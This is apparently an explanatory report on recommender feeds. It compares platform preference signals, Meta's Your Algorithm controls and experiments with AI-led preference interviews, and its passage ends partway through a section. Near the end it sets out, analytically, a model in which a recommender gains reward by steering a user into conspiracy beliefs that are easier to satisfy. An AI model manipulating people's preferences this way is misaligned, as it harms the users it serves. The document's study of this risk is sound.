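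### How platforms weigh signals other than engagement

Large platforms already add other signals to predicted engagement. Cunningham and colleagues describe what 18 people from seven platforms and several research institutions agreed on at a day-long workshop. Three kinds of signal relate to stated preferences, at least indirectly: item quality scores, surveys about particular items, and controls such as "see less like this".

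Platforms judge these signals largely by retention, which is whether people keep coming back. Effects on retention can take a long time to appear. Facebook removed some quality signals, in particular those that demoted clickbait and pages full of advertisements, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these people were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group.

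Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it. In both of these cases, a test of that length would probably have favoured the wrong weight.

Surveys come closest to an interview. A platform asks a random sample of people about an item they have just seen, for example whether it was worth their time, and trains a model to predict everyone else's answers. Five of the seven platforms in the workshop did this. One reported a weak correlation, typically about 0.2, between predicted and actual answers. Most people say yes when asked if a post was "worth your time", so that question does little to separate good posts from excellent ones.

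Meta reports that it asks a random selection of people each day to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a short video on Facebook Reels matches their interests. A small model trained to predict these ratings identifies matches with 63.2% precision, up from 48.3% for the old rules. Facebook then uses the predictions to give videos a modest boost or lower their position. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

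Asking people what they want can also increase engagement. That makes survey signals easy for a company to adopt, but it doesn't show what the company would do if following users' stated preferences reduced the time they spent in the app.

User controls provide very little data, but a rare signal can be valuable if a model can generalise from it. On Facebook, people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When the company trained a model to predict dislikes and used it in ranking, more people said posts were worth their time (up 3.3%), and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%.

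The best combination is hard to find because the full formula often has hundreds of terms and experiments can test only a few sets of weights. Platforms can also analyse past behaviour, but users and sessions differ in ways that distort the estimates. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on the best method.

### Who should set the weight

The platform knows the most about what changing the weight on stated wishes would do. It also has a reason to keep that weight low whenever following those wishes reduces the time people spend. When Facebook and Instagram gave some people a mostly chronological feed in 2020, they spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, shorter visits can be better for the person, but a company that sells advertising still earns less from them.

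Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could let users choose the balance, which Bonsai does in a simple way with its four ranking styles. Most people would probably leave such a setting alone. On most platforms only a few percent of users use the ranking controls, although one platform raised participation up to tenfold by making them more prominent. When Meta tested an option to hide like counts, 0.72% of people turned it on when it was off by default, and 35% left it on when it was on by default. The platform therefore decides the balance for a large share of users by choosing the default.

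A slider inside the feed has a further problem if people have two sets of preferences. Someone halfway through a string of posts about celebrity quarrels may turn down the weight on the wishes they stated earlier. An interview takes place before the feed appears, so it is a better time to choose. The service could also delay any slider change until the next visit.

The interviewer could ask directly: "If you keep clicking on something you told me you didn't want, which should I go by?" The answer might well vary by subject. Someone might want the system to ignore every click on diet videos but learn freely from their clicks on jokes. A single weight for the whole feed can't represent this, but a specification could give each preference its own weight. The importance ratings in the Stanford interview would be a starting point, with essential preferences overriding behaviour and mild ones giving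 way to it.

One argument against leaving everything to the user is that the tweets people chose for themselves were still hostile to their opponents, who had no say in the choice. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts gives some weight to other people's interests with almost no loss to the user.

Bell (2026) reports in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* that in December 2026 Meta began letting American teenagers opt out of Instagram's algorithm, as part of a settlement with state attorneys general. An opt-out lets users switch the ranking off, but it doesn't let them keep the ranking and give their own wishes more weight.

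### What Meta lets people ask for

Meta's main tool for stated preferences is Your Algorithm, an editable list of the topics that the system predicts will interest each person. Instagram began testing it on Reels in October 2025 and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026, according to Social Media Today. It reached the main feed in June 2026.

In a statement reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Instagram head Adam Mosseri argues that recommending posts from strangers' accounts made feeds more interesting but took away people's influence over them, because choosing whom to follow used to be the main way to shape a feed. Ranking models store content as numbers that nobody can read. Language models can now describe groups of similar content in ordinary words, which lets people see and correct what the system has inferred about them.

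At that point the tool handled only topics. Mosseri wrote that Instagram was working on requests about people, moods and types of content. Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that the tool did not let people ask for more posts from the accounts they follow. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reported that users still wanted a chronological feed of people they follow. Meta's *User Control* lists such a feed as an option, but people have to switch to it, so they can't ask for more posts from friends within the recommended feed. The Stanford interview can't grant such requests either, but Instagram knows whom people follow, so its limit is a product choice.

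In October 2026, Facebook added controls that let people type what they want to see more or less of, and its recommendations change within the same session. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that when someone marks a post as interesting or not, Facebook may also ask them to explain why.

This is the closest thing to an elicitation interview on a major platform, but it differs from the Stanford one in several ways.

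| | Stanford feed interview | Your Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | The user's own description of a feed | Topics inferred from behaviour, a typed request, or a post the user has just seen |
| What it asks about | Purpose, topics, qualities and anything left out | What the user liked or disliked about a post |
| What the user can check | A full written specification | A list of interests |
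| Effect on the ranking | The specification decides the order | The request adjusts recommendations that also depend on behaviour |

Facebook's questions concern a real post and take little effort to answer. Someone who has just rejected a video can explain why more easily than they can describe a whole feed. But the engagement ranking has usually chosen the post. If it never shows someone a thoughtful history lecture, follow-up questions won't reveal that they would like one, so they have to think of it themselves and type it in.

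It is also unclear how many people will state their preferences. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe hoped that AI assistants would get more people to do so, but doubted that users who ignore simple buttons would write whole sentences. The reporter at Social Media Today wrote of Instagram's tool, "People won't use it, of course". More people might answer a follow-up question after a click, since they have already taken the first step.

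For those who do use it, the balance between wishes and behaviour seems to change over time. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that Facebook gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period. After that, what the person watches and clicks will presumably matter more. This works well for someone who was merely curious about pottery, but someone who added long history lectures because they never manage to choose them may find that the lectures gradually disappear.

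## Experiments on whether interviews improve recommendations

GATE, which Li and colleagues released in 2023 and published in 2025, was an early test of whether a language model learns more about people by questioning them than by reading their own descriptions. The aim is to find a way of asking that makes this quantity small, on average across users:

α C(s) + β A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is the specification, which can be a written description, a set of labelled examples or the transcript of an interview. The function f is the person's judgement of each item, and f̂(s) is the model's prediction of that judgement after it reads s. C is the effort required of the person, such as the time they spend or the number of words they type, and A is the average disagreement between the person and the model. The weights α and β set how much C and A matter.

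Li and colleagues gave everyone up to five minutes, so the methods took roughly the same time and differed mainly in how much disagreement remained. The researchers therefore didn't have to choose how to weight time against disagreement.

### The GATE experiment

Each of the experiment's 388 participants used one method for one task. The tasks were to specify which online articles they would like to read (183 people), when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread (121) and which email addresses look valid (84). The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate the questions and predictions. The table shows the six methods used for the article task.

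| Method | What participants did | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | Wrote a short paragraph about what they like to read | 30 |
| Random examples | Judged real news articles picked at random | 30 |
| Varied examples | Judged real news articles picked from 15 different groups in turn | 31 |
| Generated examples | Judged articles that GPT-4 had made up | 30 |
| Yes-or-no questions | Answered GPT-4's questions | 31 |
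| Open-ended questions | Answered GPT-4's questions | 31 |

All participants in this task then saw the source, title and a one-paragraph description of the same 16 real articles, and said whether they would like to read each one. GPT-4 estimated the probability of a yes for each article. If it estimated 0.8, the method scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

The main measure also rewarded speed. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 make its predictions from what each person had said by the end of each minute, then measured the area under the curve of its scores over time. Suppose one method improves the score by 0.10 in the first minute and then stops, while another improves it by 0.02 every minute. After five minutes both have gained 0.10, but adding up the total gain so far at the end of each minute gives 0.50 for the first method and 0.30 for the second.

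For articles, open-ended questions did reliably better on this measure than written descriptions and both kinds of real examples. They also did better than written descriptions for email addresses, and about as well as them for the loaf of bread.

GATE's advantage was less clear on other measures. When Li and colleagues compared only final scores after five minutes, GATE was still generally ahead, but not always reliably. They infer that the questions bring most of their benefit early. In the 2023 version of the paper, GATE outperformed written descriptions in seven of ten settings when the measure took speed into account, and in six of ten when it didn't.

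They also measured how well the predictions separated the items a person accepted from the ones they rejected. The improvements were smaller on this measure, particularly for open-ended questions, and varied more from person to person. This separation matters for a recommender because a feed can work with inaccurate probabilities as long as the right items come first.

GPT-4 is several generations behind the best models of late 2026. A newer model would probably ask better questions, but it would also infer more from a written paragraph, so the gap between the two methods could grow or shrink. When Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to a later model, GPT-4o, open-ended questions still did reliably better than the alternatives for articles. The results were weaker for email addresses, partly because GPT-4o took careless answers too literally. One person said that an address need not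 have a full stop after the @ sign, and GPT-4o concluded that they would reject "user@domain.edu".

An open-weight model, Mixtral, performed about as well as GPT-4 but tended to get stuck on a subject. After one participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about disaster planning for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, it asked whether they had read about how running builds resilience in emergencies.

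### How well people thought they had described themselves

The GATE experiment also gives some direct evidence of the articulation gap in recommendation. People who had written a paragraph about their reading rated how well it covered their preferences, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating fell from 5.3 before they saw the 16 test articles to 3.9 afterwards. In the loaf-of-bread task, it fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

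However, GPT-4's questions about articles raised fewer points people hadn't considered than its questions about bread or email addresses did. Questions about what people like to read may mostly prompt them to mention things they already know.

Participants could also look back at their answers while judging the test items. Li and colleagues told them to go with their instincts if these conflicted with their answers, but couldn't check whether they did. Anyone who tried to be consistent with their earlier answers would have made the model look more accurate.

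A larger limitation is that nobody received any recommendations. The researchers chose the 16 articles, whereas a recommender has to pick the best few items from thousands. At that scale, a small misunderstanding of what the user wants can fill the top of the list with the wrong kind of item.

### The Stanford study of 400 people

Popowski and colleagues had people judge complete feeds. They recruited 400 regular users of X in the United States through two crowdwork sites and paid them $11 for about 40 minutes. The study had five steps:

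1. Participants listed three to five kinds of feed they might enjoy and chose one.
2. They wrote a description of the posts they wanted to see. The feed built from this description was the baseline.
3. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the interview or to a guided rewrite, in which they wrote another description with more instructions.
4. The system built a feed from the result and showed it beside the baseline, in random order.
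5. Participants rated the top 20 posts in each feed on a seven-point scale, then said which feed they preferred and how strongly.

The instructions for the guided rewrite covered much the same questions as the interview. People were to consider what they would use the feed for, which topics they wanted, how they wanted to feel, and what to prioritise or avoid.

| | Interview group | Guided rewrite group |
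|---|---|---|
| Preferred the new feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the baseline | 29% | 28% |
| Chance of a result this uneven if neither feed were better | 0.4% | 53% |

Among people who had a preference, 62% of the interview group chose the interview feed, and 54% of the guided-rewrite group chose the feed from their rewrite. The interview therefore helped more people than it harmed, but a substantial minority preferred the feed from their first description. People in the interview group were also more likely to have a strong preference, either for or against the interview feed.

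The interview feed led the baseline by 19 percentage points and the guided rewrite led it by 5, a difference of 14 points. With about 200 people in each group, the margin of error for that difference is roughly 16 points either way. Popowski and colleagues found a modest difference between the groups using a more sensitive test, which accounted for how strongly people preferred a feed. The p-value was 0.028, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

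Ratings of individual posts also favoured the interview feeds. Participants liked 56% of the posts in their interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the baseline feeds. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more liked post and one fewer disliked post. The guided rewrite made no reliable difference to the ratings.

Nobody rated both an interview feed and a guided one, and Popowski and colleagues did not directly compare the two kinds of feed in their analysis of post ratings. A reliable improvement in one group and an unreliable one in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. The comparison is also harder because people who had been interviewed rated even the baseline posts more strictly. The overall preferences are therefore better evidence that the interview did more than the written instructions.

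Participants' comments give examples of what an extra liked post might be. One who wanted a feed about habits and productivity got a study routine and a tip about working in short timed sessions from the interview feed, while the baseline had more vague motivational statements. Another, who had asked for very funny videos with good editing and jokes, preferred the interview feed because it had more political satire. Others were glad to avoid self-promotion, flag burning and a post about a sick dog, none of which they had thought to exclude.

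### What the guided rewrite rules out

Popowski and colleagues compared the interview with both people's first descriptions and a guided rewrite, which gave people a second attempt, more time to think and a reminder to consider purpose, tone and exclusions. The guided rewrite barely helped, which suggests that these alone do not explain the interview's success.

One reason is that people changed so little. Many noticed that their two feeds shared posts, and some could not tell the feeds apart. The guided rewrite therefore tests what people do when given good instructions, but it doesn't test how well a thorough written description would work. Participants had just finished one description for a fixed payment, so they had little reason to write a much longer one.

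It also leaves open whether the benefit came from the questions or from the extra time people spent answering them, because the interview took longer than the guided rewrite. The GATE experiment, by contrast, gave every method the same time limit.

Another possibility is that GPT-5 improved the specification without learning much from the user. It filled in the template, which includes bands of scores, only after an interview, whereas the system seems to have used the written descriptions unchanged. The bands may help the ranking model separate good posts from mediocre ones, whoever supplied the details.

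Researchers could test this with a third group, in which GPT-5 fills in the same template from the first description without asking any questions. If people liked those feeds as much as the interview feeds, a service could skip the interview. If they didn't, that would be good evidence that the answers themselves matter.

### How much work the interview was

Participants rated their workload while the system was building the feeds. They used most of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, with scales from 0 to 20.

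| Measure | Guided rewrite | Interview | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | – | – | No |
| Effort | – | – | No |
| Time pressure | 3.9 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Frustration | 4.0 | 3.4 | Yes |
| Feeling of success | 15.1 | 17.1 | Yes |

The interview took more time, but people felt less rushed, probably because answering a question is easier than wondering what else to write. One person in the guided group said they felt "afraid that I was getting it wrong somehow". Most people in both groups had no complaints, and the differences in time pressure and frustration were small on a 20-point scale. The GATE participants likewise found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description.

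People gave the success rating before they saw either feed, so it measures their confidence in the description. That confidence was sometimes misplaced, since 29% of the interview group later preferred the baseline.

The ratings also come from paid participants. Someone setting up a feed at home can quit partway through the interview, and a study like this one would not include people who did that. To measure how much the interview's length matters, a service would need to record how many people start it and how many finish.

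### The earlier study of 102 people

Popowski and colleagues had tried an earlier version of the interviewer with 102 people. Each participant again wrote a description and then did either an interview or a guided rewrite. Participants rated the posts and also chose the better post in each of 20 pairs from their two feeds.

| | Baseline | Guided rewrite | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts participants approved of | 60% | 60% | 67% |
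| Posts participants disapproved of | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Pairs in which the feed's order matched the participant's choice | 48% | 51% | 61% |

The baseline matched people's choices no more often than chance, which is about half the time. The interview feeds matched those choices more often than the guided feeds did, and the difference was reliable.

The measure depends on which posts each feed included as well as how it ordered them. If a feed contained only one of the two posts, it counted as ranking that post higher. When one post appeared only in the interview feed and the other only in the baseline, choosing the interview feed's post automatically counted as agreement with that feed. The 61% therefore partly repeats the finding that people liked the interview feed's posts more.

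But participants did not prefer the interview feeds overall. In the interview group, 40% preferred the interview feed, 38% preferred the baseline and 22% had no preference. In the other group, 31% preferred the guided feed, 25% preferred the baseline and 44% had no preference.

Interviews could improve the average rating of posts without improving the feed as a whole, because that average doesn't measure what the feed lacks. The participant who wanted positive posts and got fashion could have found many of the fashion posts pleasant and still missed what they had asked for. As in the later study, interviews also produced stronger opinions on both sides, which largely cancelled out.

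### What changed between the two studies

Popowski and colleagues then revised the interviewer, mostly to stop feeds from becoming too narrow or failing to reflect the main request. They added the importance ratings, the score bands, more reasons to end a stage, and the rules about suggesting common kinds of posts and broadening narrow requests.

The two studies also differed in design. In the later one, participants began by listing several kinds of feed, saw their two feeds side by side instead of one after the other, and rated posts on a seven-point scale instead of a five-point one. The researchers recruited only people who used X, whereas the earlier study included people who used Facebook or similar services.

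We therefore can't tell which change raised the lead from 2 points to 19, or whether any of them did. The earlier interview group had only about 50 people, so the margin of error on its lead was more than 20 points. The first version of the interviewer could have been as good as the second, or noticeably worse than a written description.

The later study deserves more weight because it was about four times as large and because Popowski and colleagues had calculated beforehand how many people they needed. It also tested a version they had improved after seeing where the first one failed. Further revisions might help again.

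### Interviews about taste in photographs

The Stanford system had no information about its users except what they told it. Most recommenders already have a long record of each person's behaviour. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) used photographs to test what an interview adds to such a record.

Thirty people in their twenties, 25 of them men, each used a scale of 1 to 5, in half-point steps, to rate 300 photographs of people, animals, landscapes, buildings and plants. They then typed answers in Japanese to 35 questions from two AI agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

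Fifteen questions were about what people liked to see in images, ten about their reactions to images, such as goosebumps, and ten about their general likes and dislikes. After each reply, one agent wrote a summary, suggested hypotheses about the person's taste and listed points to explore. The other agent used these notes to choose and word the next question. The two agents worked at the same time and shared a record of the conversation. An interviewer for feeds could use the same arrangement to keep track of contradictions without making the user wait.

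To predict ratings, Abe and colleagues began with a neural network that had learned which photographs people generally like, and trained it further on the person's own ratings. They then added features in three steps:

1. Claude looked at the photographs for which the current predictions were most wrong, read the notes from the interview and proposed descriptions of what might matter to this person.
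2. A smaller language model scored how well each description fitted each photograph.
3. A statistical model combined these scores with the neural network's prediction.

Of the 300 photographs, 255 were available for training and choosing the model, and 45 were reserved for the final test. The neural network alone was wrong by an average of 0.561 points and the full system by 0.549, an average improvement of 2.3%. For photographs that people had given the top rating, the full system's errors were 21% smaller on average. This is encouraging, because a feed depends most on recognising the best items, but the result comes from only 59 ratings.

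Abe and colleagues also trained the system without the interview, which shows how much of the improvement came from the questions. The table gives the average error for the full system and some of the other versions they tried.

| Version of the system | Error without the interview | Error with the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.552 | 0.549 |
| Same, with another statistical model (a random forest) | 0.553 | 0.553 |
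| Full system without the neural network | 0.616 | 0.619 |

They conclude that the interview was crucial, because the full system was reliably better than the neural network only when it included the interview. But the interview reduced the error by just 0.003 points, about a quarter of the total improvement. Of the ten versions they tested both with and without the interview, eight had a lower average error without it, one had the same error and one had a higher error. These results suggest that the interview contributed very little.

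The main reason may be that the system already had 255 ratings from each person. Cruz and colleagues likewise found that text helped most when people had little history. An interview should help more when a feed is built from scratch. The questions about photographs were also fairly general, like those in the interviews by Su and colleagues that hardly improved predictions about dilemmas.

### Comparing the predictions with people

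Abe and colleagues also had each participant predict how five others would rate the 45 test photographs, after seeing each person's 255 ratings and interview notes. On average, the participants' predictions were worse than those of all the AI systems, and their mistakes tended to lean towards their own tastes.

The full system was more accurate than the best of the five human predictors for 22 of the 30 people. The neural network without any interview also beat the best human for 22 people, so the study is weak evidence that interviewing gives AI the advantage.

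More than two weeks after the first session, participants rated the 45 photographs again. On average, the system's predictions were closer to the original ratings than these new ratings were. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture someone's taste at a particular moment better than that person can later.

A simpler explanation is that a person's ratings may vary a little from day to day around a stable taste. The difference between two of their ratings includes the variation on both days, while the error of a steady prediction is affected only by the variation on the first. A system's prediction can therefore be closer to the original rating than the person's second rating is, without capturing their taste any better.

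When asked whether the interview had given them a clearer understanding of their own taste, participants gave average ratings above 6 out of 7. As with the feeling of success in the Stanford study, people can find an interview valuable even when it does little to improve the predictions.

### Order, recognition and the supply of posts

In both Stanford studies, participants wrote the baseline description first. Popowski and colleagues could not reverse the order, because answering questions about tone and exclusions would have changed what participants wrote in the description. The guided rewrite also came second, so the order alone is unlikely to explain why the interview did better. But because of the order, the studies tested an interview that builds on a description, not one that replaces it.

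Participants may have recognised the feed built from their interview, which is harder to rule out. The feeds appeared in random order and without labels, but someone who has just told an interviewer that they live in Northeast Ohio can easily guess which feed is full of road closures there. They may favour it because they worked harder on it, or because they want the researchers' idea to succeed. The guided rewrite is only a partial control, since it took less work and often produced a feed that looked like the baseline.

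The earlier study gives some reason to think the bias is small. Its participants also put work into an interview and could have recognised the result, yet they split almost evenly. A better test would mix all 40 posts into a single list before people rate them, as Milli and colleagues did with tweets. Participants could still recognise some posts, but they would find it harder to favour a whole feed.

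The fixed supply of posts probably put the interview at a disadvantage, because fewer posts match a more detailed specification and they run out sooner. With a larger supply, some of the people who found their interview feeds irrelevant might have preferred them. On the other hand, participants in the main study were told not to ask for very niche topics, particular people or pictures, so the results provide little evidence about how an interview would handle those requests.

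The stored posts also could not be up to date. The feed had no live posts, so the participant who asked for real-time scores in four sports could only judge whether the posts looked like the right kind of update. This affects both feeds equally, but it makes the test less like ordinary use, where a well-chosen post may be worthless a day late.

Each study also took place in one sitting, so participants judged 20 posts from each feed once. Some already found the interview feed repetitive, and a narrow feed is likely to become more tiresome over several weeks. Popowski and colleagues suggest that people's specific preferences may change faster than their general ones. The second round of photograph ratings shows that even simple judgements can shift within weeks. But people might value a precise feed more once they rely on it for something, such as keeping up with research.

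Finally, the studies did not include an ordinary engagement ranking. Participants compared two feeds that a language model had built from their own words. The results show that an interview can improve on a written description, but not that people would prefer either feed to the one they already have. Carroll and colleagues came closer to that comparison in their study of film recommendations, but tested typed requests without an interview.

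## Whether an interview discovers preferences or shapes them

These experiments judged an interview by how much people liked the resulting feed. A good rating could mean that the interviewer found out what the person wanted, or that the questions changed what the person wanted and the feed matched the new preference.

On the discovery view, people already have preferences about a feed, and an interview brings them out. On the construction view, people form at least some of their preferences while they answer, so the questions help shape them.

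### Bets in a Las Vegas casino

The construction view grew out of experiments in which people gave conflicting answers to two questions about the same things. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a review article from 1995, describes one that he and his fellow psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Participants considered pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

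| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 1 in 12 | 24 chips | Gain of 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 10 in 12 | 5 chips | Gain of 9 chips |

Each person chose one of the two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. People chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% put a higher price on the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot.

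If these people had a settled preference, both questions should have revealed it. According to Slovic, people who have to name a sum of money start from the sum they could win and don't adjust it downwards enough. When they choose, they focus more on the chances of winning. In a later experiment, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding and controlled for 13 possible flaws, but the reversals remained.

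Slovic's article "The Construction of Preference" opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches. In a later book with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic ask whether people must sometimes make up their preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones.

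The casino bets were a favourable case for this view because they were unfamiliar and equally good on average. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets where people could practise, see the results and pay heavily for inconsistent choices. Slovic applies the construction view mainly to choices that are complex and perhaps unfamiliar. A feed interview probably includes both questions like these and simpler, more familiar ones. The participant from Northeast Ohio already knew where they lived, but someone who has never thought about how sharp the jokes in a comedy feed should be may well decide when the interviewer asks.

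### What would count as success

The discovery view holds that a right answer exists before the interview starts. On this view, the best interviewer doesn't influence that answer, and researchers can judge the interview by how well the specification predicts choices the person would have made without the interview.

When someone forms a preference during the interview, there is no earlier answer to compare it with. Slovic quotes an article he wrote with Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory about surveys that ask what people would pay to protect the environment. They argue that survey designers should work as architects, "not as archaeologists", and help people build a value they can defend. The test is then whether the process was open and free of arbitrary influences.

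It also matters whether people are still content with the result later, and careful questioning doesn't guarantee that. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, had people evaluate two types of poster and choose one to take home. Those who had to think about their reasons chose a different type from the others and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. People who look for reasons seem to concentrate on features that are easy to put into words. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students about brands of strawberry jam, and those who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings.

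A feed interview could go wrong in the same way. "Clear and well-sourced" is easy to say and sounds sensible, but the charm of a particular writer is hard to describe. Follow-ups that ask what a person likes about something are probably the riskiest, because they ask for reasons directly. Questions about which sports to include are much less like the poster experiment.

Some preferences formed this way don't last. Simon (2008) found that the changes people made to their preferences while reaching a decision had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in a second. This suggests that an interview may not influence the person for long, but the resulting specification may go on favouring posts that the person wanted only briefly.

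### Later judgements with and without a model's questions

Li and colleagues checked whether GATE had influenced the preferences of the people it questioned. For each test item, such as an article, they compared the share of people who said yes in two groups. One group had answered GPT-4's questions or judged its invented examples, and the other had only written a description of their preferences. If GPT-4 had made people like health articles more, for instance, a larger share of the first group should have said yes to them. The shares were about the same, and Li and colleagues concluded that GATE had no effect on preferences.

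This is decent evidence against a strong push in one direction. It is weaker evidence that individuals' preferences stayed the same, because it compares groups. If the questions made five people keener on an article and five others less keen, the totals would not change. An interview that adapts to each person is quite likely to shift people in different directions like this.

The groups were also small. In the article task, 30 people wrote descriptions and 92 interacted with GPT-4, so the two groups' answers about any single article would have had to differ by around 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Writing a description may also help people form preferences, so the comparison group may have been influenced too.

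### Stricter ratings after an interview

In the Stanford study, Popowski and colleagues did find a change when they compared how the two groups rated the posts in their baseline feeds. People who then did the guided rewrite rated these posts higher than people who had an interview, with an odds ratio of 1.36. If an interviewed person had a 50% chance of rating a post above a certain point on the scale, someone in the guided rewrite group would have had about a 58% chance.

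Everyone wrote the first description before learning which group they were in, so the baseline feeds should have been equally good on average. The difference must come from how people rated them. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more exacting, because they had to think about what they wanted.

Interviewed people rated their interview feeds higher than their baseline feeds, but the odds ratio was only 1.28. By these estimates, they rated even the interview feeds slightly lower than the other group rated its original feeds. A company that interviewed half its users and compared average satisfaction between the two halves could conclude that the interview had made feeds worse.

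The interview may have helped people notice faults they would otherwise have tolerated (the discovery view), or it may have given them new standards that few posts could meet (the construction view). Alternatively, because participants saw both feeds side by side, the better posts in the interview feed may have made the baseline look worse. Researchers could rule this out by asking interviewed and uninterviewed people to rate the same posts before either group sees a finished feed.

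### Copied suggestions

Participants often repeated or pasted in the interviewer's suggestions, so it is hard to tell from their answers whether they recognised exactly what they wanted or took the first reasonable option.

Popowski and colleagues think the suggestions helped people work out what they did and did not want, as well as express preferences they already had. They describe participants doing this by adopting an option, editing it or reacting against it, so an option that someone rejects can be as useful as one they accept.

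Researchers could measure how much the suggestions shape what people ask for by offering "recent discoveries" as an example to half the people making a science feed, and "fun facts" to the rest. If each group's specifications leaned towards the example it had seen, the suggestions would be having an effect. The researchers could then build both versions for everyone and see whether people still preferred the one they had been led to.

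### Helping people form preferences

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that AI agents should help people construct preferences, because many people don't know enough to have them yet. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time can't usefully answer a question about tread depth if they don't know that it affects which ground is safe to walk on.

They borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of feature, according to what a person needs before having a preference about them. The feed examples in the table are invented.

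| Kind of feature | What the person needs | Example from shopping | Example from a feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Price | Which sports to cover |
| Experience | Some examples | The shape of a neckline | How sarcastic the jokes should be |
| Credence | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Whether to include preprints, which other scientists haven't yet reviewed |

To test the idea, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features. For each feature, participants could answer, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody could answer all ten straight away. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. They differed in which features they needed help with.

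The study counted any written preference as a success, though, so it doesn't show that people cared about these new preferences or would still have held them the next day.

Saracay and colleagues then built a test called CoShop, with 300 simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item that a real person bought or rated highly. At first the shopper knows only a few of the features they want, and they learn about others when the agent asks, shows or explains in the right way. After up to five turns, the agent recommends five items. The shopper picks one, and the agent succeeds if it is the target.

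Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time in CoShop. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when shoppers could answer any question, and 27.7% when they needed examples and explanations to answer some. The best result in any of the three domains was 56%.

None of the five models explained a technical feature without being asked. About a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of items with complete ones, the model's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Newer models may do better, but the advice to show and explain more would also apply to a feed interviewer, since the Stanford one mostly asks questions.

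CoShop is closer to the discovery view than the paper's argument suggests. The shopper's target exists from the start, every preference they form is correct by definition, and they never change their mind. An agent can therefore teach them too little but can't mislead them. The test measures how well agents inform people, but not the risk that an agent will talk someone into choosing the wrong product.

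### Why a system might steer people

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study that danger mathematically. (Three of them later worked on CTRL-Rec.) They let a person's state of mind, θ, change over time, partly because of what the system does. In simplified form, a system that tries to please the person at every step maximises

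Σₜ R(aₜ | θₜ)

where aₜ is what the system does at step t and R is how much the person likes it, given their state of mind at that step. This seems a reasonable aim, but it rewards the system for moving people into states of mind that are easier to please.

In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and showing him one scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the totals are as follows:

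| Number of steps | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 800 |

From the third step on, converting Bob is the better strategy. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible states of mind, where the change from one to the other can't be reversed. If the average score after the change is higher than the system could ever achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

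Optimising only for the person's original preferences, Σₜ R(aₜ | θ₀), creates a different problem. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him believing them, and even draw him back if he loses interest. Asking him again periodically may not help, because while he still believes them, he will ask for more of the same. A feed that follows a fixed specification resembles this case.

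Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A recommender that optimises only for the next step still rewards clickbait, because users lose trust later.

### Whether a platform's interviewer would do this

The argument holds only if the interviewer can change how people later react to posts, some wishes are easier to satisfy than others, and somebody uses those reactions to improve the interviewer.

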